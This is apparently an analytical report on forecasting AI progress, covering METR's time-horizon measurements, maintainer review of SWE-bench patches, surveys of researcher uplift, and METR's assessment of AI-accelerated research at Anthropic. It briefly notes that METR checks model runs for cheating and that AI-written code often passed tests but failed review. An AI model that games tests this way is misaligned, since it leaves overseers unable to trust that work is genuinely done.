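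This matters less when forecasting a date than when making a claim such as "progress has doubled". Backtests can show which scale has extrapolated best, regardless of what its units mean. Setting a threshold on that scale is harder because it requires knowing what a model with a given score can do outside the test.

### From passing tests to usable code

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured this last link for software. Four maintainers of three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and decided whether they would merge each one into the project. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, without being told which changes were by humans and which by AI.

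The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or didn't meet the project's standards.

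METR also found that the acceptance rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than the benchmark score. The gap should widen even if acceptance stays a constant proportion of the score, so this doesn't by itself show that the benchmark was becoming a worse guide to usefulness. In this sample, the models passed the tests on 32% of tasks in mid-2024 and 66% in September 2025, a fitted rise of about 28 points a year. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged about 57% of the benchmark score. At a constant 57%, acceptance would have risen by 16 points a year and the gap would have widened by 12, slightly more than METR found. METR itself considers the 9.6-point difference weak evidence, because it shrinks to about 4 points, with a large margin of error, when only record-setting models are counted.

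The proportion varies between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the benchmark score hardly reflects.

The tasks were also small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average. The AI models had a single attempt and could not respond to the reviewer as a programmer normally would. METR thinks better prompts and feedback could fix many of the problems, so the 57% figure applies to unaided first attempts and is not a limit on what these models could do.

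If the proportion stays at 57%, even a perfect benchmark score would leave the AI changes well short of the human acceptance rate. A forecaster therefore can't extend the benchmark's trend to predict when AI will reach that rate. That would require a trend in the proportion, and five models are too few to establish one.

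## METR's time horizon and the threshold for automated coding

Time horizon is measured in human working time, a unit that has meaning outside the test. Forecasters can therefore estimate how long a task AI must be able to do before it can replace a company's programmers, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Timing the tasks and fitting the curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. David Rein of METR described some of them in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP. One of the shortest, which takes a few seconds, is to pick out the file most likely to contain a password. A medium one is to write 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small table of data. One of the longest, which takes about eight hours,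 is to repair a neural network's embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words), which are in scrambled order.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, who get the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an estimate.

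Counting only people who succeed makes some hard tasks look easy. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a mathematician may solve a simple differential equation as quickly as anyone else multiplies two-digit numbers. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. AI can already solve olympiad problems that few people can, yet it has struggled with chores like booking a flight. Rein hopes that task length captures something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

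Each model then attempts every task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits an S-curve,

success rate = *σ*(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%. For GPT-5, the forum comments in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) give a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, 5.5 times shorter. That makes *β* about 0.57, so on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, GPT-5 should succeed 36% of the time.

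On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance on each task.

Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *t* is the task's length and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. For GPT-5 this predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, well above METR's estimate of 25. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so even fairly short ones include some that the model can't do. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because estimating them would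 require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### The record since 2019

Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
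| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

GPT-5's time horizon is longer here than the original estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes because METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January using a larger set of tasks. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals.

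From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled about every seven months, the same average Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every three and a half months. Because that period is so short, the estimate depends heavily on the models chosen as its start and end points. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Four months is a reasonable round figure for the recent doubling time.

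The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But if every task is really twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same.

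An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. For example, if METR hired better programmers for its harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an ordinary expert would need. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

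### Too few long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails, as well as tasks it can do, to estimate the task length at which its success rate is 50%. The longest tasks in METR's suite take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, which was then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

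In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The old trend implied a little under 20. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. That estimate alone is weak evidence for a new acceleration, though. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown from 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 8 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, well inside the interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate.

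Longer tasks would narrow the intervals, but METR has to build them and then find out how long they take people. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite had human timings. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing three people on each of 30 such tasks would cost at least $720,000. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers willing to leave their jobs for weeks. Timing a year-long task also takes a year regardless of budget, and at the recent pace the models' horizon would grow eightfold in that time.

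*BRIDGE* (2026) explores estimating how long a task takes people from how well AI models do on it, which would avoid a new human study for every benchmark. But for tasks longer than any that people have been timed on, the method has to assume that the relation between human time and difficulty for AI still holds, which is what a forecaster needs to check.

METR's latest update, from November 20, 2026, is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are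 weaker at judgement than at coding.

Two of the new tasks show how large the difference can be. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work, since nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. A single horizon estimated mostly from checkable tasks therefore overstates what AI can do in the less checkable parts of research.

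### One month or 100 years

Even with better measurements of time horizons, we wouldn't know how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo asks whether it needs one month or 100 years. Since 100 years is 1,200 months, that range spans about 10.2 doublings (log₂ 1,200). AI would take 3.4 years to cross it if the horizon doubled every four months, and 6 years if it doubled every seven. The interval for Mythos Preview is wide, but it covers only 2.7 doublings, or 11 months at the faster pace.

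One month is a plausible threshold because programmers seldom spend longer on work they can't split into parts. The threshold could be much higher, because METR's tasks are easier for AI than real work of the same length. They are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, so the recorded times are probably longer than someone who already knows the project would need.

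Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using data that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use by their own staff. At 80% success, the horizon on internal work was about 12 minutes for OpenAI's models and about 9 minutes for Google's. Naam estimated that the same models' horizons on METR's tasks would be 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. METR had not tested these models, so Naam inferred those horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds error. Some of the internal requests may also have been impossible for anyone, which would make the real-work horizons too short.

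Even so, these ratios can turn a threshold of one month into one of many years. Suppose a company would dismiss its programmers once AI succeeded at 80% of real month-long tasks. If Naam's factor of 33 held at that length, AI would need an 80% horizon of 33 months on METR's tasks. If the 50% horizon were still 5.5 times as long as the 80% one, as it was for GPT-5, the threshold would be a 50% horizon of 15 years. At four months per doubling, AI would reach that threshold two and a half years after it reached a 50% horizon of one month.

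Both ratios could easily change. Naam finds that the horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If that continues, the threshold on METR's scale will keep rising as the models approach it, so no fixed number of months will be right. But four months of data from one company can't establish such a drift, especially if staff gave the AI harder work as it improved.

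### Faster than exponential?

The date also depends on whether the doubling time stays constant. The AI Futures Project argues that it should eventually shrink. AI will probably one day do better than people at tasks of every length, and in the group's view its time horizon will then be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so at some point the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially.

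The argument depends on how the horizon is defined. METR's version measures how often AI succeeds, not whether it outperforms people. People often fail at very long projects, so an AI could outperform them at every task length and still have a finite 50% horizon if it succeeded at fewer than half of century-long tasks.

An infinite horizon makes more sense if the horizon is defined as the task length at which people start to do better than the AI, but estimates using this definition are extremely unstable. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* applies it to Claude Opus 4.5 and gets the figure in its title, about 840,000 years. If well-paid people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as METR's human testers did, the model's horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes. Yet the estimated date at which AI matches people would only move from early to late 2026. When the success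 curves for people and the AI are nearly parallel, a small shift in one greatly changes the task length at which they cross but hardly changes how long the AI needs to overtake people.

Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If an AI makes mistakes at a constant rate, corrects a fraction *c* of them, and fails the task when it leaves one uncorrected, then its horizon in Ord's half-life model is proportional to 1/(1 − *c*). Raising *c* from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon, and so does raising it from 95% to 97.5%. If *c* rises by the same amount each year, each doubling therefore comes faster than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite when *c* reaches 100%. If the share of uncorrected mistakes instead halves at regular intervals, growth is exponential. Ord's model can't be used to predict which will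 happen, and the last few mistakes may be the hardest to correct.

Faster-than-exponential growth would make the threshold matter less. In the table, the horizon starts at 16 hours in April 2026, which is within the interval for Mythos Preview, and a month is 160 working hours. The 10% reduction is only an example.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 100 years |
|---|---|---|
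| Always 4 months | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2030 |
| Always 7 months | Early 2028 | Early 2034 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 7 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | End of 2027 | Autumn 2030 |

In the third row, the doubling times of 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on add up to 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in summer 2029. At this pace, it crosses Kokotajlo's whole range in about a year and a half, rather than 3.4 years. A forecaster who is confident of this kind of growth can leave the threshold vague, but has to defend the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

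The record gives that confidence little support. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves on models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because growth shows no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would give very different ceilings. Growth has sped up since then, as a faster-than-exponential curve predicts, but a single increase in the growth rate when companies scaled up reinforcement learning would also fit the data so far.

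*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve on which the 80% horizon reached 4 hours at the end of 2025. In August, a comment in *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that GPT-5 had only reached 25 minutes. The horizon would have had to double about every six weeks to reach 4 hours by the end of the year. The best 50% horizon was around 5 hours by then, and 80% horizons are usually several times shorter, so the forecast was too high. Greenblatt had thought that a large scale-up of reinforcement learning might bring the 50% horizon to 8 hours by August, but found that progress in 2025 was only about 50% faster than the historical rate. These misses are evidence against a steep curve that begins in 2025, but a gentler curve, or one that steepens only at horizons of weeks, remains possible.

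The choice of unit affects the answer too, as it does for the Epoch Capabilities Index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the same problem for every measure of AI capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found an example in METR's data. Using results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, Fithian fit a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily at most other lengths. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

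That flat stretch covers most of the distance between GPT-4 and o1, so it can't explain why growth was faster after o1. If anything, the later models' doublings were harder. But it shows that the curve can flatten over a range of task lengths, and nobody knows whether it flattens again at weeks or months. If it does, AI would pass through those lengths quickly, as the AI Futures Project expects. If difficulty rises more steeply there, perhaps because long projects depend on judgement, the doublings would slow.

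### Long coding tasks and automated research

METR warns against reading an 8-hour horizon as the ability to automate every job with an 8-hour day. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that AI did worse on its messier tasks and when people rather than automatic tests judged the work, as with the SWE-bench code changes. It also found that horizons in other fields grew roughly exponentially, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI is a hundred times behind in some necessary skill, it lags by 6.6 doublings, or more than two years at the recent pace.

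This matters more for automating research than for automating coding. Some forecasters treat the ability to complete a year-long software or machine-learning project as the point when AI has automated AI research. Critics doubt this because METR's tasks come with a clear specification and, in effect, the tests already written. Researchers also have to decide which project to spend a year on, notice when it is no longer worthwhile, and manage the people or AI systems working on it. A horizon calculated from forecasting, writing or graphic design tasks would pass one year at a quite different date, and the coding data don't show which date is relevant to research.

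*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports the critics. Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

The critics' point has a limit, though. If AI beat people at long tasks across a wide enough variety of work, including the open-ended kind that METR has begun to test, it would be surprising if humans still did most research. Forecasters could then date the automation of research by the necessary skill that AI is slowest to acquire. To include judgement, they would need a record of progress like the one for coding, and METR has only just begun to build one.

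## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Labour uplift directly measures how much AI helps a company's own researchers, which a long time horizon doesn't show. This makes it attractive to forecasters such as Kokotajlo, but there is hardly any past data to extrapolate. Most of the measurements come from METR and Anthropic, none predates 2025, and few repeat an earlier measurement.

### The 2025 trial and its successors

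In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. For each issue, such as a bug to fix, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. AI made the developers about 20% slower on average, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.2 divided by 0.8). METR's Thomas Kwa (2026), who recounts these results in an analysis of uplift at Anthropic, attributes the effect partly to inexperience with AI.

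The trial used models from the period of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown it measured applies to older models. The participants' mistaken belief about their own speed is still relevant, because most later estimates of uplift rely on self-reports. METR also had an AI agent attempt a few of the trial's tasks alone. Its code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review (METR, 2025), much like the SWE-bench code that maintainers later rejected.

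Kwa writes that by 2026 developers wanted to use AI so much that METR could no longer run a randomised trial to measure the uplift. Such a trial needs developers who will work without AI on some of their issues. Those who still agree to do so probably gain least from AI, so even a trial with enough volunteers could underestimate the uplift.

A survey avoids this problem but again relies on self-reports. METR (2026) asked engineers and researchers how AI tools had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4-fold to twofold, depending on how METR measured it. METR expected a difference of this kind. If AI makes a chart in two minutes that would otherwise have taken two hours, the task goes 60 times faster, but the chart may not have been worth two hours of work.

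On the same question, survey respondents also put the change in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and predicted 2.5-fold for March 2027. In Kokotajlo's simplest forecast, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. This excess rises from 0.3 to 1 between the first two dates, a doubling time of about seven months, and from 1 to 1.5 between the last two, a doubling time of about 20 months. Uplift would reach 20 in summer 2028 at the faster rate and in 2033 at the slower one.

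Kokotajlo's threshold of 20 is for coding uplift, not the value of someone's work, so neither date is a proper forecast. The March 2025 figure is also a recollection. METR's trial measured a slowdown at about that time, and if uplift was below 1, there was no excess above 1 to double.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's employees use newer models than most programmers do, including unreleased ones. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports their estimates of how much AI increases their own productivity. With Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the median estimate was twofold and the mean 2.5-fold. With Mythos Preview, the estimate was about fourfold. The informal figure of 12 that Cotra cites came later in the year.

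Lifland and colleagues fit an exponential to such self-reports and project a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028. They think the exponential may put the date too late, because it leaves out AI's effect on its own development, but that the self-reports may overstate the speedup. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their uplift by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in METR's trial, the fourfold gain they reported was about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same as people have gained experience and AI has improved.

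The meaning of a fourfold gain is also unclear. Ryan Greenblatt defines it strictly in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By his definition, AI gives fourfold serial labour acceleration if Anthropic would do equally well without AI but with technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were this useful. Todd reports that Greenblatt put the productivity gain at about 1.6 times.

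METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report as evidence that its models could not automate research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

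### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also measures how much code a typical engineer merges per day. In *When AI builds itself*, this amount is flat from 2021 to 2024. It starts to climb in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and reaches eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

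Kwa tried to work out how much faster research becomes when researchers produce eight times as much code. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1−*β*),

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets *β* at one half and assumes that AI doesn't help with anything else. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or 2.83.

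This formula sets the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily code can substitute for other work such as planning experiments, to 1. If *σ* is below 1, extra code helps little without more of the other work. Kwa allowed *σ* to vary and worked out how much AI must speed up each hour of coding to produce the eightfold rise.

| *σ* | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
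|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with *σ*. If *σ* is low, researchers move their time out of coding, so only a very large hourly speed-up could have produced that much code. If *σ* is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The differences in coding time and hourly speed-up cancel this closely only because eight happens to be close to *e*², or 7.4.

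The result depends much more on *β*, which Kwa says a fuller analysis should vary. With *σ* at 1, the uplift is 4.3 if researchers used to spend 70% of their time coding and 1.9 if they spent 30%. It falls below 2 if they spent less than a third.

Kwa worries most that the new code is not equivalent to the old. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI code may also be longer. In METR's trial, developers' changes added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has grown longer by 1.83 times, roughly the middle of that range, the uplift is only 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write code that hardly matters, such as a program to draw a diagram of a project's tasks, because AI makes it easy or because it is fun.

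On the other hand, if AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's final estimate of the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5, although others at METR disagree. Data on code output alone can't narrow the range much further, because it doesn't measure whether AI has helped researchers choose better experiments, and because outside Anthropic, too, programmers' output has risen much faster than the amount of software they release.

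In April 2026, between these measurements, Anthropic judged that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. Kwa's estimate is compatible with that, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, a labour uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, and doubling research speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

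### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to estimate the overall speed-up, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

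METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

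METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, but that other factors had contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

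If the pace doubles and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.8. If AI instead supplies 80% of the increase in the logarithm of the pace, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use.

To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted evidence including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The redacted evidence may not be decisive, since METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

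Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement and independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for this work. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic had also offered a job to one member of the METR team, who declined, and a colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

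The benchmarks could be misleading too. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration. When METR includes all developers' models, the speed-up falls to 1.4, as Lorica noted. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more to the benchmarks. Anthropic's newest models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, so their scores are less informative than the older ones.

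### A jump or a faster trend?

Data from Anthropic's public models alone are also consistent with a single jump in capability when Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Anthropic could have caused such a jump by training a larger model, without AI speeding up its research at all.

Mowshowitz thinks this is a valid reading of the public data, but that the unreleased models in METR's report rule it out. Those models continue to rise along a steeper line after Mythos Preview. Adding them and the other recent models raises the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic had published the 1.7 estimate with an earlier model.

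The unreleased models are evidence against a jump with no change in pace, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. If the faster trend starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, the line is 1.69 times as steep. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes them to be earlier versions of the same models. If so, they add less information than two separate models would.

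The forecast depends on which of these alternatives is right. METR's faster line rises by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. Two more years at that pace would add about 58 points. A jump plus a moderate acceleration, to 1.65 times the earlier rate, would add about 50, which is close to METR's figure. If Mythos was only a jump, the gain would be about 31.

dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and doubled only recently. That would be worse news than a steady doubling, because the pace would still be rising. However, the error bars are wide enough that dprkay can't rule out a single straight line plus noise.

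### Causes other than AI assistance

Even if Anthropic's progress has sped up, AI assistance may not be the main cause. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had in 2024. People attributed OpenAI's speed-up to reinforcement learning for reasoning rather than to AI assistance, because AI agents were not yet good enough to do much research. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up could be the same effect a year later.

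This would help explain why METR finds less acceleration when it includes other companies. Those companies' progress before October 2025 already included the gains from reasoning, so their baseline was higher. It explains pretraining less well, because Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, and reinforcement learning hardly changes a base model's loss. METR agrees that other factors contributed in late 2025, when nostalgebraist says the break occurred. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why the fast pace has lasted, and Anthropic has redacted METR's reasons for attributing it to AI.

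Hiring is another possible explanation. By dprkay's estimate, the number of capabilities researchers has been growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring. One thought it mattered most, and the other ranked it among the top two causes. A third researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted but labelled as a non-AI factor. Hiring could explain an acceleration only if it had sped up, because steady hiring also contributed to the earlier pace.

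Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes much of the acceleration to growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a separate quantity. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after allowing for growth in experiment compute.

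In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and experiment compute both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in research speed on a log scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. A forecaster needs to know how much each input contributed, because AI can keep getting better at research after a company runs out of money for chips, and the speed-up would then be smaller than the past record suggests. To explain past growth, one could still credit AI with the whole 80%, because Anthropic bought the extra chips to keep up with its AI-assisted researchers.

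### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

The amount of experiment compute also matters for Cotra's reasoning from METR's estimate to a labour uplift of about 10, which assumes that experiment compute has grown no faster than before.

The same calculation works for speed-ups other than a doubling. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency originally grew threefold a year, raising the overall pace by a factor of *p* requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of *p* + 1.26(*p* − 1), where 1.26 is ln 4 ÷ ln 3. The table shows the required speed-up for different values of *p*, without Cotra's allowance for new ideas becoming harder to find.

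| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour uplift, experiment compute on its old trend | Labour uplift, experiment compute rising by the same extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 11 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 31 | 5.5 |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes a range of 2.8 to 31 for labour uplift. The chain makes a moderately uncertain measurement much more uncertain because the uplift rises with the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic has matched the uplift with extra compute, the last column applies, and doubling the overall pace requires an uplift of only 3.3.

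Cotra's allowance for harder ideas is also a guess. Suppose algorithmic progress has run at 2.5 times its old pace for six months, making algorithms 2.3 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If the research effort needed for further progress rises in proportion to that lead, sustaining the pace takes a labour uplift of 2.5² × 2.3², or about 33, but if the effort rises only with the square root of the lead, it takes about 14. The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's informal 12 therefore only weakly supports the chain.

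Kwa's estimate for the spring is harder to reconcile with METR's benchmark estimate. With Greenblatt's exponents, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.77 and the overall pace by a factor of only 1.3. METR's benchmark estimate covers the twelve months from October 2025, and uplift must have been even lower in the first half of that period. For AI alone to have doubled the pace over the whole year, it would have had to help with much more than code. More plausibly, other factors caused part of the speedup at first, as METR thinks, and AI's contribution grew quickly over the summer.

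Cotra's tenfold uplift means that each researcher gets as much done as if they had ten days to think, read and type for every day that passes in the outside world. This is more than the output of a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way. On this reading, Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speed-up by hiring more people, however many.

### Davidson's three stages

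Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) separately considers what METR's finding implies about how soon AI will automate research and whether progress will keep accelerating after that. If the report is right, AI is closer to automating research than Davidson had thought and is approaching that point faster, so the evidence for earlier automation is strong. The evidence is more moderate for an intelligence explosion, which would require AI's improvement of itself to speed up over time even if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

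In the first of Davidson's three stages of feedback, more capable models provide more research labour. Anthropic's index rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress, much less than Davidson would have expected AI to need before providing so much extra labour. This stage therefore looks much stronger than it did before.

In the second stage, more labour has to produce more research overall, even though experiments need chips. The doubled pace is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson takes more seriously the milder view that scarce compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, which a doubling is too small to test. Researchers may also need ever larger training runs to discover some algorithms. METR saw no significant bottlenecks in the next twelve months, but with little confidence, and Anthropic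 redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. So Davidson now thinks this stage is only slightly stronger than before.

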